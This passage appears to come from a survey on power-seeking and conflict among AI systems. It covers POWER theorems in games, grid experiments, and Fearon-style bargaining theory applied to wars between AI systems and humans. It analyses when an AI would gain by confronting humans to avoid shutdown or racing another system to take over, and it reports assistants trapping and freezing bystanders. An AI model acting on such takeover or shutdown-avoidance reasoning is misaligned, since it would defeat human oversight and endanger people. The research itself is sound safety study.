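The agents don't have to know in advance that they are copies. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate. Each begins with a probability α that the other is its copy, and assumes that if the other is not a copy, its strategy was drawn independently from the same pool. By cooperating instead of defecting, an agent gains 1 if the other is a copy and loses 1 if not, so it cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

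Each round in which both defect makes this more likely, because copies always match and strangers match only by chance. Suppose that, when facing a defector, half the strategies in the pool defect in the first round, 40 per cent defect in both of the first two, and 25 per cent defect for ever. If α is 30 per cent, it rises to 46 per cent after one round of mutual defection and 52 per cent after two. From the third round on, both agents cooperate. If α starts at 10 per cent, it never gets above 31 per cent, and they defect for ever. In general, they end up cooperating if

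α > m/(1 + m),

where m is the share of strategies that always defect against a defector (25 per cent here, which gives a threshold of 20 per cent).

Identical agents can therefore cooperate or defect, depending on their initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues give a reason to expect a high α. MUPI agents consider simpler universes more probable, and the description of a universe with two copies of one program is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different programs of similar length. This argument is good when the agents are exact copies, but weaker when they are systems that rival companies have trained separately. Such systems may still have come to use similar methods.

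Correct predictions also don't guarantee good choices. An agent may wrongly believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be disastrous. If it never departs, it never discovers the mistake, even though it predicts everything that actually happens. A MUPI agent is especially prone to this mistake because it might treat the departure itself as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

No computer could run the framework's ideal agents, which revise their probabilities exactly and consider hypotheses that cannot be computed. Developers instead train real models by making many small adjustments on batches of data, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical version would probably lack a grain of truth. They leave open how much of the benefit would remain. The framework also requires all the agents to use the same oracle, whose answers are consistent from the start. This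 is a strong assumption to make about rivals, because in a game like chicken the oracle's answers would already determine who swerves.

### What carries over

Single-agent results do apply once everyone else's strategy is fixed. Fixing B's policy also fixes the rule T_A, so A again faces a single-agent problem, which Meulemans and colleagues call its personal environment. If B reacts to earlier moves, the state has to include a record of them. A's problem then has one optimal value, and an extra option can't lower it. If the personal environment is a finite MDP with the symmetry that the POWER theorems require, those theorems hold in it too.

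But B's behaviour may remove that symmetry. In the example with two rooms, the right room gives the agent more options because it can stay at either R1 or R2. Suppose B permanently occupies R2 and keeps A out. From R1, A can now only stay where it is, while from L1 it can still stay or alternate with L2, so the left room now offers more options.

Fixing the others' strategies also helps describe an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is optimal in its own personal environment, so no agent passes up power it would profit from taking if the others kept their strategies. But this personal environment depends on which equilibrium the agents play, and the single-agent theorems can't determine that.

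The bigger limitation is that POWER compares how well an agent would do with different goals or from different positions, and the other agents may respond to those differences. In the steering wheel example, if B keeps swerving with probability 2/3 after A locks the wheel, driving on gives A an average of 8/3, the same as before. Locking the wheel therefore gains A nothing in a single-agent analysis. But if B sees the locked wheel and swerves in response, A gets 4.

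The theorems are therefore most useful when other agents can't see what an agent is doing, can't respond in time, or have no reason to care. That might be true of a very fast system among slow ones, or of one small trader in a large market. It is much less likely for several advanced systems of similar ability that watch one another closely. Any claim about which positions give one of them power has to account for how the others will respond.

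## Extending power-seeking results to several agents

One way to account for other agents is to specify their strategies and then ask how well an agent could do against them. Stavrianos and Turner (2021) used this idea in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* to extend POWER from one agent to several.

### POWER in a game

They start from a Bayesian game, in which chance gives each player i a type tᵢ that determines its goal. All the players know how likely each combination of types is, but each learns only its own. The players then act at the same time, and each one's reward depends on its own type and on everyone's actions. Player i's POWER is

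POWER(i, σ) = E[ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ].

Here σ is the full set of strategies, fᵢ is the reward player i can expect from action aᵢ if the others follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ, and E averages over i's possible types. Player i's POWER is therefore the highest reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if nobody else changed strategy.

A player's POWER depends on the other players' actions but not on its own. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A's POWER is 3 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, whatever A chooses.

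Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to c, their POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares each player's actual payoff with the most it could get given the others' strategies. The actual payoff is never higher, and the two are equal only if the player is already making a best response. The actual payoffs add up to c, so the maximum payoffs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only if every player is making a best response, that is, at an equilibrium.

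In matching pennies, suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, with A winning if the coins match.

| Strategies | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random, evenly | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| A always shows heads, B chooses at random | ½ | 1 | 1½ |
| A always shows heads, B always shows tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, B could win every round by always showing tails, while A can't beat a random opponent more than half the time. In the third row, B wins every round, but A could win instead by switching to tails. The sum exceeds 1 by the total of what each player could gain by switching while the other doesn't.

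As players improve, they stop leaving such openings and the sum falls towards c. From then on, one player can gain POWER only if another loses it. Stavrianos and Turner call this power scarcity and suggest it might explain why agents would start to fight over resources only once they became sufficiently advanced.

### Whether the theorem is obvious

In a comment on the post, Adam Shimi said the theorem seemed to formalise the obvious point that if you play a zero-sum game better, the other players are less able to get what they want. Turner replied that the theorem had surprised him, and that he didn't believe it at first, because he had expected the players' POWER to add up to the same number whatever their strategies. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the single-agent results. Shimi then reread the post, realised he had missed that each player's POWER is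 defined with everyone else's strategies held fixed, and became a little more excited about the work.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised the harder problem that the players' combined POWER is greatest when they all play badly, even though bad play doesn't increase the total they receive. Turner thought this reflected something real about power and that intuition was wrong. POWER makes sense as a measure of opportunity, since in a chess game between two beginners, either could win easily by playing perfectly. But neither knows how, so POWER is a poor guide to who will end up in control.

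Before settling on this definition, Turner considered defining power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts. In matching pennies, that would give each player ½ in every row of the table. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a similar worst-case definition, in which the power of a person who takes advice from an AI system is the value they can guarantee even if the system chooses its messages to harm them as much as possible. This definition doesn't require predicting the system's strategy, but it can understate the power of a person with friendly partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gives A a power of only 1, even if B is certain to cooperate.

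*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) holds the other players' preferences fixed instead of their strategies, so those players can still change their strategies in response. Any definition of power that depends on other people's behaviour also depends on who is predicting that behaviour. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham note that an AI system and the person whose power it is estimating may have different beliefs about what other people will do.

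### Where scarcity stops

The constant-sum assumption is very restrictive because it requires two players' goals to be exact opposites. If A's goal changed while B's stayed the same, their rewards would no longer add up to the same number. The assumption therefore excludes the case that worries many people most, in which an AI system's goal has nothing to do with what humans want.

Stavrianos and Turner conjecture that in other games too, gaining power tends to reduce the power of others. This isn't always true, since in the prisoner's dilemma each player's POWER rises from 1 to 3 if both switch from defecting to cooperating. Better play can also raise the players' total POWER. In the earlier game of chicken, the total is 4 if both drivers drive on, because each could get 2 by swerving, and 5⅓ in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

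The definition also excludes locking the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Turner said that moving first in this way gives an agent a kind of power over others, but that he and Stavrianos weren't trying to capture it. In a later note on his own copy of the post, he warned that it treats reward functions as goals. He now considers this a misconception, because rewards in training shape how a system behaves and need not become its goals.

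### Unrelated goals on a small grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, and the posts that led up to it, studied agents with unrelated goals. Such agents may have several equilibria, so the researchers avoided the problem by making the agents learn in a fixed order:

1. They draw a pair of goals, one for agent H, which represents a human, and one for agent A, which represents a powerful AI system.
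2. H learns the best policy for its goal while A moves at random, much as a person might learn to live in nature before any AI exists.
3. They freeze H's policy, and A learns the best policy for its own goal against it.
4. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and average the results to get each agent's POWER in every state.

The justification for freezing H is that an AI system might learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still. H's POWER therefore measures how well its earlier policy performs in a world that A has since learned to exploit. The original definition instead assumes that an agent does as well as it can.

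The first environment was a three-by-three grid. The two agents could occupy the same cell, so there were 81 joint states. A goal gave each joint state a random reward between 0 and 1. Harris and Suo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states. A positive correlation means that states that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, and a negative correlation means that they tend to be bad for the other.

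If the agents always have the same goal, the correlation is exactly 1. H has slightly more POWER when A is in the centre and H is in a corner (0.921) than when their positions are reversed (0.914), because A makes better use of the extra freedom to move.

If the goals are independent, the correlation is about −0.5. H now has the most POWER when it is in the centre and A is in a corner. A's POWER hardly depends on where H is, apparently because A can exploit H's fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. The agents tend to disagree about which positions are useful even though their final goals are unrelated, a result the researchers call instrumental misalignment by default.

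They also tested partly aligned goals, drawing identical goals for the agents with some probability and independent ones otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

The 20 per cent figure depends strongly on how the researchers mixed the two kinds of goal, so it doesn't mean that an AI system needs to share 20 per cent of our values. Harris also points out that the goals of A and H can be highly correlated overall even if the states A likes best, and would steer towards, are among the worst for H.

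The agents in this grid have unrelated goals and can't block each other, but they still conflict because each goal assigns rewards to joint positions. H therefore cares where A is, and every time A moves, H faces a new set of rewards. If each agent cared only about its own position, A's position would have no effect on H's POWER and the correlation would be zero.

### When the agents can get in each other's way

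Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells. In some runs, they forbade the agents to occupy the same cell, so one agent could block a corridor. The agents' goals were independent in every run. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

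Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Each had fewer moves when the other stood next to it, so they shared a small interest in keeping apart.

Blocking made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and A's POWER was highest when H was inside it and A was close enough to trap it there. H's POWER was low in the same states. As the researchers raised γ, signs of the blocking option appeared quite abruptly somewhere above 0.9. An agent that puts little weight on later rewards gains almost nothing from trapping another.

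Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. The results also depend on how A behaves while H is learning. Early tests suggested that H was easier to exploit if it had learned alongside an A that moved predictably instead of at random.

The larger limitation for a world of several advanced systems is that A always dominates. A learns with full information about H's policy, which can't change, while H never considers that A might exist. Harris acknowledges that the definition isn't very useful for analyzing a chess game between equals. When a reader asked whether two agents with the same goal might still fight because neither could tell what the other was thinking, he replied that the model couldn't be used to answer that either. The experiments do show that unrelated goals can be enough for conflict, but not what happens when both sides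 can adapt.

### When confronting humans pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI system would gain by seizing control. In the model, the system earns a reward r at every step while it is running, and humans shut it down with probability p at each step. It can instead confront them, at a one-off cost C. Confrontation always succeeds, and the system then earns r for ever, starting from the next step. Its incentive to confront is the difference between the two values:

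Δ = [−C + γr/(1 − γ)] − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If a system receives a reward of r = 1 per step, has a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and faces a shutdown probability of p = 0.01 per step, taking over is worth 99 minus the penalty for confrontation, and cooperating is worth 50.25. The system therefore gains by confronting if the penalty is below 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the threshold falls to about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the system wouldn't confront even if there were no penalty, because it would lose a step's reward, which is worth more than the discounted future reward it would gain.

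Saklakov then adds a human who can either trust the system or shut it down first, and concludes that peace is an equilibrium if Δ is negative but not if Δ is zero or more. The claim about zero is wrong under the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium. When Δ is zero, a cooperating system gains nothing by attacking, so it has no reason to change its strategy, and the human has no reason to shut it down.

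A more serious problem is that the model holds p fixed, even though p describes what the human does. Saklakov concedes that a system expecting an attack would have a greater incentive to confront. The reverse also holds. If trusting the system means never shutting it down, then p = 0 and the formula reduces to

Δ = −C − r.

This is negative however far-sighted the system is, because the system would be giving something up to remove a threat that doesn't exist. The same system can therefore have an incentive to confront a human who might shut it down and none to confront a human who never will. However, the model assumes that a takeover brings nothing except safety from shutdown. A system that could earn more than r without humans in the way might still attack. People also have good reasons to keep their ability to switch an AI system off.

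### Whether one aggressor makes conflict unavoidable

Saklakov conjectures that if even one of several AI systems has an incentive of zero or more, every equilibrium involves some conflict. The paper doesn't model several systems, but a small change to its formula is enough to test the conjecture.

Suppose that a second system, B, might help people resist, so that A's attempt succeeds only with probability q. If it fails, A is shut down and earns nothing more. A's incentive becomes

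Δ = −C + q · γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = r = 1, A gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 52 per cent. If B helps the humans and this keeps A's chance at 40 per cent, A does better to cooperate, though it would have attacked without B's involvement.

B can also make an attack more attractive to A. Suppose that B might seize control itself, which raises A's risk of shutdown from 1 to 5 per cent per step, and that A could end this threat by taking over first. The value of cooperating then falls from 50.25 to 16.8 for A, so A gains from any attempt with more than an 18 per cent chance of success. Saklakov mentions this kind of race, in which one misaligned system confronts humans early to get ahead of another.

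A's incentive therefore depends partly on B, so the conjecture can be read in two ways. If A's incentive is measured as if A were alone and sure to win, the first example refutes the conjecture. If it is measured given what everyone else does, the conjecture is true for any incentive above zero, but only because an agent that would gain by attacking is by definition not in a peaceful equilibrium. Neither reading shows that one ambitious system makes conflict unavoidable, and the main difficulty is predicting what B would do.

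### Helping one person at another's expense

The systems considered so far pursue their own goals. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants whose only objective was to increase one person's influence.

This work builds on a measure called empowerment, which is high when an agent's actions make a large difference to where it ends up. Formally, it is the mutual information between the agent's actions and its future states. Some researchers have proposed training assistants to empower people because this avoids guessing what they want. Earlier studies mostly tested the idea with one assistant and one person.

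Yang and colleagues added a bystander. In their grid environments, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star. They don't compete for it, since both can stand on it at once. The assistant tries to increase the user's empowerment, or one of three similar measures of the user's influence or choice.

In one layout, the user starts trapped in a corner. The assistant learns to push a box into a hallway, which increases the user's empowerment but blocks the bystander's way out. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without moving the box. The bystander also lost influence when the assistant could only push boxes, and when the assistant had no body and could move any box on the grid. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more and more often during training, although its objective didn't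 include the bystander.

The researchers then varied the positions of the star and of a key that each person had to reach before the star. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. This is strong evidence that the harm didn't depend on what the two people wanted. But all 110 versions had the same walls and narrow hallway, and Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment requires such a bottleneck, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this harm would happen elsewhere.

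Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective largely solved the problem. In those 106 versions, the assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned less reward than before. Extending this remedy to a crowd would also be difficult, because the assistant would have to know what every bystander could do.

This loss differs from one caused by power scarcity. In a constant-sum game at equilibrium, one player can gain POWER only if another loses some. Here the assistant could have freed the user without trapping the bystander, but its objective didn't favor doing so.

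### Capacity and reasons to harm

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) proposes a concept that takes such relationships into account. The paper argues that the usual concept of artificial general intelligence is a poor guide to risk because it ignores how other agents affect what a system can do and how it behaves. It defines "power-intelligence" as an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. A dangerous AI system, on this account, has high power-intelligence and relations to other agents that might give it a reason to harm them. The paper examines competition, dependence and complementarity as such relations.

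An AI system's capacity to act is different from its reasons to act. In the example with two AI systems, A can be equally capable whether B helps people resist or threatens to seize control, but A's reasons to attack are very different in the two cases. Likewise, an AI system that depended on people to maintain its hardware would have a reason to keep them alive, however capable it was. Someone still has to decide which environments count as similar under the definition, and a system could score high on one class of environments and low on another.

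Of the results in this section, only Stavrianos and Turner's theorem is general, and it requires agents with exactly opposed goals. For other agents, the experiments support the weaker claim that an agent can reduce others' power without being hostile to them, either because its goals are unrelated to theirs or because it is trying to help someone. The experiments don't establish that this is the usual outcome among advanced AI systems. That depends on what the systems can do to one another and on whether they can all gain by cooperating, as they can in the prisoner's dilemma, though even then they might fail to cooperate.

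## Why agents with conflicting objectives fight when a bargain would suit both

Agents that want incompatible things still have a reason not to fight, because both lose something by fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a theory of war between states on this observation. The two sides could agree in advance to terms similar to those a war would produce and avoid the losses. A war therefore isn't fully explained by each side expecting to gain from it. If the leaders were rational, something must also have kept them from finding a better deal or from trusting it.

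### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. A then expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

In general, A's share has to lie between p − c_A and p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the costs of war as fractions of the stake. The width of this bargaining range depends only on the costs. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100 percent of the stake. A stronger A would therefore get better terms but would have no more reason to fight.

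Fearon's result requires that the sides can divide the stake and that neither likes to gamble. He thought few leaders liked to gamble, with Hitler as a possible exception. We can be less confident about AI systems, because their objectives might take unusual forms. A system that valued only near-total control would get nothing from a 60 per cent share, so it might prefer a 60 per cent chance of everything.

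### Private information

The range can disappear if the two sides are too optimistic. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at only 0.5. A then expects 70 from a war and B expects 40, so no division of the 100 can give both sides that much.

Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should make the same estimate of how a war would go, so if their estimates differ, at least one side must know something the other doesn't. Both could gain by sharing what they know, since this would reveal the deals that both prefer to war. They don't because each side also wants good terms, and so has a motive to mislead the other.

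Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army's improvements. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan would have weakened its attack by explaining its plan.

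War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose again that A would win with probability 0.6, and that A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing what a war would cost B. The cost is 10 with probability 0.4 and 30 with probability 0.6. B will accept a demand of up to 70 if its cost is 10, and up to 90 if its cost is 30. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If A demands 90, it gets 90 with probability 0.6 and a war worth 50 to A with probability 0.4, for an average of 74. A therefore demands 90, and they fight 40 per cent of the time.

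A could ask B how much a war would hurt it, but B would answer 10 whatever the truth was, hoping A would demand less. Fearon proves that if neither side loses anything by talking and A doesn't choose its demand at random, talking changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

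B can make its claim more believable by doing something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops. But these signals often work because they carry a risk of war.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a later paper, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example above, whether A's demand leads to war depends on a cost that A can't observe.

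### Deals that one side will later want to break

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight because of a commitment problem, in which an agreement that would be better for both fails because one can't assure the other that it will keep its word later.

Suppose the dispute lasts for ten periods, with 100 at stake in each. A war costs each side 10, once, and settles all the remaining periods. A would win a war fought in the first period with probability 0.6, and a war fought in any later period with probability 0.9.

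If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If it waits, A can give it at most the full 100 in the first period. After that, B could expect only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80 from a war, so A need not offer it more than 80 for the nine remaining periods. Peace therefore gives B at most 180, so B attacks.

Both would do better under a deal that gave B 40 in every period. B would get 400 in total and A would get 600, compared with 390 and 590 from an immediate war. But from the second period on, A could expect 800 from a war and only 540 from keeping to the deal. B knows this, so it can't rely on A's promise. B attacks because it expects a later peace on much worse terms, not because it fears that A will attack.

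In Fearon's version, the dispute goes on for ever, and each side discounts later payoffs by a factor of δ per period. With a stake of 1 in each period, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift. When δ is close to 1, the right-hand side is tiny, so B's cost of fighting does little to restrain it. The same is true in the ten-period example, because a higher cost makes war less attractive to B now but also lets A impose worse terms later. B would rather wait only if a war cost it more than 300.

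The speed of the shift matters more. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in nine equal steps, A could avoid war by giving B 70 in the first period and a little less in each later one. B would get 390 in total, as much as it could expect from an immediate war.

An advantage from striking first can also make deals impossible to trust. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and fighting would leave each of them 10 worse off. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, A needs at least 65 to hold back and B needs at least 45, which is more than 100 in total. Fearon doubts that this advantage is often large enough to rule out every deal, but even a smaller one narrows the range of deals both sides would keep, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

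Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded that Finland give up some tiny islands he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

### Stakes that the sides cannot divide

If A and B are fighting over a throne, neither can take 60 per cent of it. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war between rational agents, but he finds it less convincing than the other explanations. The sides could compensate each other with money, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A lottery that gave A the throne with probability 0.6 would match the odds of the war and save each side 10.

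However, the loser of the lottery would get nothing and might then prefer to fight. The lottery works only if something makes the loser accept the result, so bargaining over an indivisible stake can still fail because of a commitment problem.

### Humans and AI systems

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us, just as people don't bargain with ants.

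Goldstein argues that AI systems and humans would find it unusually hard to predict who would win a war between them. Test scores can't be converted into a chance of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. This uncertainty alone needn't cause a war, because both sides might make the same cautious estimate. But their estimates could differ, because they may analyse evidence in very different ways and many people may refuse to take an AI opponent seriously. Each side would also have the usual reasons to bluff.

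The commitment problem might be worse still. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and they might learn to improve themselves. Humans would then be in B's position in the ten-period example, facing an opponent that will soon be much stronger. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational agents can often keep reaching bargains when power shifts gradually, which makes sudden shifts the main worry.

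Some of the most obvious compromises would also shift power. An AI system that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and so would humans who allowed it to improve itself, even within limits. Finland feared the same effect in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some of its islands.

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war spreads once it starts. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit their fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limited war and total war are both equilibria, so each side will limit its fighting only if it expects the other to do the same.

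The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies find limits on their fighting by relying on obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons. These focal points work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that we could spare in return for their sparing ours, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

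These are good reasons to think that some familiar causes of peace might be missing, but Goldstein doesn't estimate how likely war would be. His model also has only two sides. He argues that the AI side could be one system, many copies or a loose alliance, as long as it can coordinate well enough to threaten human states.

### Two AI systems

Some of Goldstein's reasons depend on the differences between people and machines. Two AI systems would probably make decisions at similar speeds, and neither is likely to dismiss the other as a tool. Both would have hardware and running copies to lose, so they could find focal points more easily, such as leaving each other's data centres alone. But a limit that suited both systems might not protect people elsewhere.

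The information problem would at least partly remain between two AI systems. They would also have no earlier wars to learn from, and test scores would be just as poor a guide to which would win. Copies of the same model might know each other's abilities well, but systems from rival developers might not, especially if the developers kept their best methods secret.

Power shifts would give two AI systems a reason to fight only if one grew stronger relative to the other. If both improved at the same rate, A's chance of winning might hardly change. But rival developers are unlikely to make every advance at the same time. A system that expected its rival's next version to be much stronger would have the same reason as B to attack early.

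One of Goldstein's remedies could make conflict between AI systems more likely. He suggests that AI systems with very different designs might find it harder to join forces against humans. But he also argues that agents that analyse evidence differently are more likely to disagree about who would win a fight, and this would apply to such systems too.

### Different ideas of a fair deal

The bargaining range usually contains many deals, and the two sides want different ones. In the first example, A might insist on 60, which splits the savings from peace equally. B might insist that A take no more than 52, because this is closer to equal shares. If neither gives way, they fight, even though each knows exactly what the other wants and either deal would be better for both than war.

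An agent may have reason to reject a deal that is better for it than fighting, because always accepting such deals invites others to offer it the worst one. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that AI systems might therefore commit themselves to rejecting unfair offers, or might learn to reject them through competition in training or from human examples.

People's ideas of fairness vary. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. According to research cited by Torges, Western university students usually offer an average of 42 to 48 per cent, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

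Agents can disagree about which bargain is fair because there are several formal rules of fairness. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that agents using different rules may each regard the other's offer as exploitation, even if both can see all the payoffs.

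Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested this with small learning agents. In one of their games, two players each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Player A's payoff is listed first.

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
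| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the highest total payoff, and Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most. Choosing by a coin toss that both players can see maximises the product of their average payoffs. Each choice follows a reasonable principle, but players who follow different principles may end up at different concerts.

The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically cooperated with partners they hadn't trained with. In a repeated version of the concert game and a more complex grid game, they did slightly worse with new partners that shared their idea of fairness, and much worse with those with a different one. In the grid game, some agents mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

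Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch to another rule when they noticed their partner using it. Two such agents failed to coordinate only when they had no rule in common. But an agent that would accept either of two rules ended up following whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on. An agent that expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to be stubborn, and two stubborn agents may get nothing.

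All the agents knew one another's payoffs, so private information can't explain these failures. The experiments show that disagreement about fairness can be enough to prevent cooperation, but they don't show how often it would do so between advanced systems.

### Preferences for harming others

The explanations so far assume that both sides would prefer some deal to fighting. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, also consider cases where this is false because fighting doesn't leave the agents worse off by their own standards.

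A preference for harming others can have this effect. Suppose each side's objective is its own payoff plus w times the other's, as in the earlier version of the prisoner's dilemma. This changes the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war in the dispute over 100.

| w | Bargaining range for A's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 70 |
| −0.5 | 56.7 to 63.3 |
| −1 | None |

When each side gives the other's payoff a weight of w = −1, it cares only about how far ahead of the other it is. A war that lowers both sides' payoffs by 10 leaves that difference unchanged, so neither has anything to gain from peace. Two AI systems whose only aim was to outrank each other would be in this position even if neither felt malice.

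If A wants to harm B but B doesn't want to harm A, some deals are still possible, because B can offer terms under which A gains a lot and B ends up only slightly better off than it would in a war.

### Whether aligned and capable systems would still fight

Torges argues that aligning each AI system with what its developers want doesn't remove the risk of bargaining failure. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments would both have regarded a nuclear war as a moral catastrophe and would probably have preferred complete surrender to it, but they still came close to nuclear war. AI systems that faithfully served rival governments could inherit those governments' disputes and private information.

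Alignment could still make war less likely. Clifton and colleagues note that a conflict costly for people will probably, though not necessarily, be costly for the AI systems too. A system that cares about people would count human deaths among its own costs, and higher costs widen the bargaining range. If a war cost each side 30 instead of 10, A and B could agree on any share for A between 30 and 90. But they might disagree about which of these deals was fair, and a large enough shift in power could still make B attack.

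One reply is that highly capable systems would find the bargain. They would have a strong incentive to look for one and would make fewer mistakes than human leaders. They might also be able to prove what they know or bind themselves to keep a promise.

This reply is strongest when a misjudgement causes the war. In the ten-period example, however, B attacks without making any mistake, and greater intelligence would help only if it let A make its promise binding. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, A makes no mistake either, since it chooses the best demand it can given what it knows.

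Torges adds that equally intelligent systems may start with different assumptions about how others behave, perhaps because of chance differences in training. One might then make a threat that it considers credible and the other takes for a bluff. The systems could look for a rule to settle their disagreements, but each possible rule would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. Torges thinks they might reason together and agree on something both could accept, but doubts that training would reliably produce systems that reason this way.

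Agents may be able to avoid a fight without agreeing on what is fair. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two systems that each commit to demanding 60 per cent of a resource before learning what the other has done. Either could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but the other might exploit that promise by demanding more.

The agenda proposes that the systems make the same demands as before but agree in advance on a less destructive way to settle a clash. For example, A and B could replace their war with a lottery that had the same odds, which would save each of them 10. The group expects advanced AI systems to use such arrangements by default, but worries that an early mistake by the systems or their developers could prevent this.

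Torges thinks developers may find it easier than their systems would to agree on compatible ways of bargaining. Developers know less about which rule would favour their own side, but they can already see that both sides would lose from a war.

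## Whether AI systems could make binding commitments to one another

In the ten-period dispute, A and B would both have gained from a deal, but B couldn't trust A to keep it once A grew stronger. People often deal with this commitment problem through conditional promises. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a legal contract, in which each party commits itself on condition that the other does too. Two powerful AI systems might have no court to enforce a contract, but because they are software, each might be able to show the other exactly how it will decide.

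### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the prisoner's dilemma so that each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz considered this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 2 each. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. The players cooperate in a single round, with no threat of later retaliation. They also don't need the evidential reasoning that led identical agents to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because B's move causally depends on what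 A submits.

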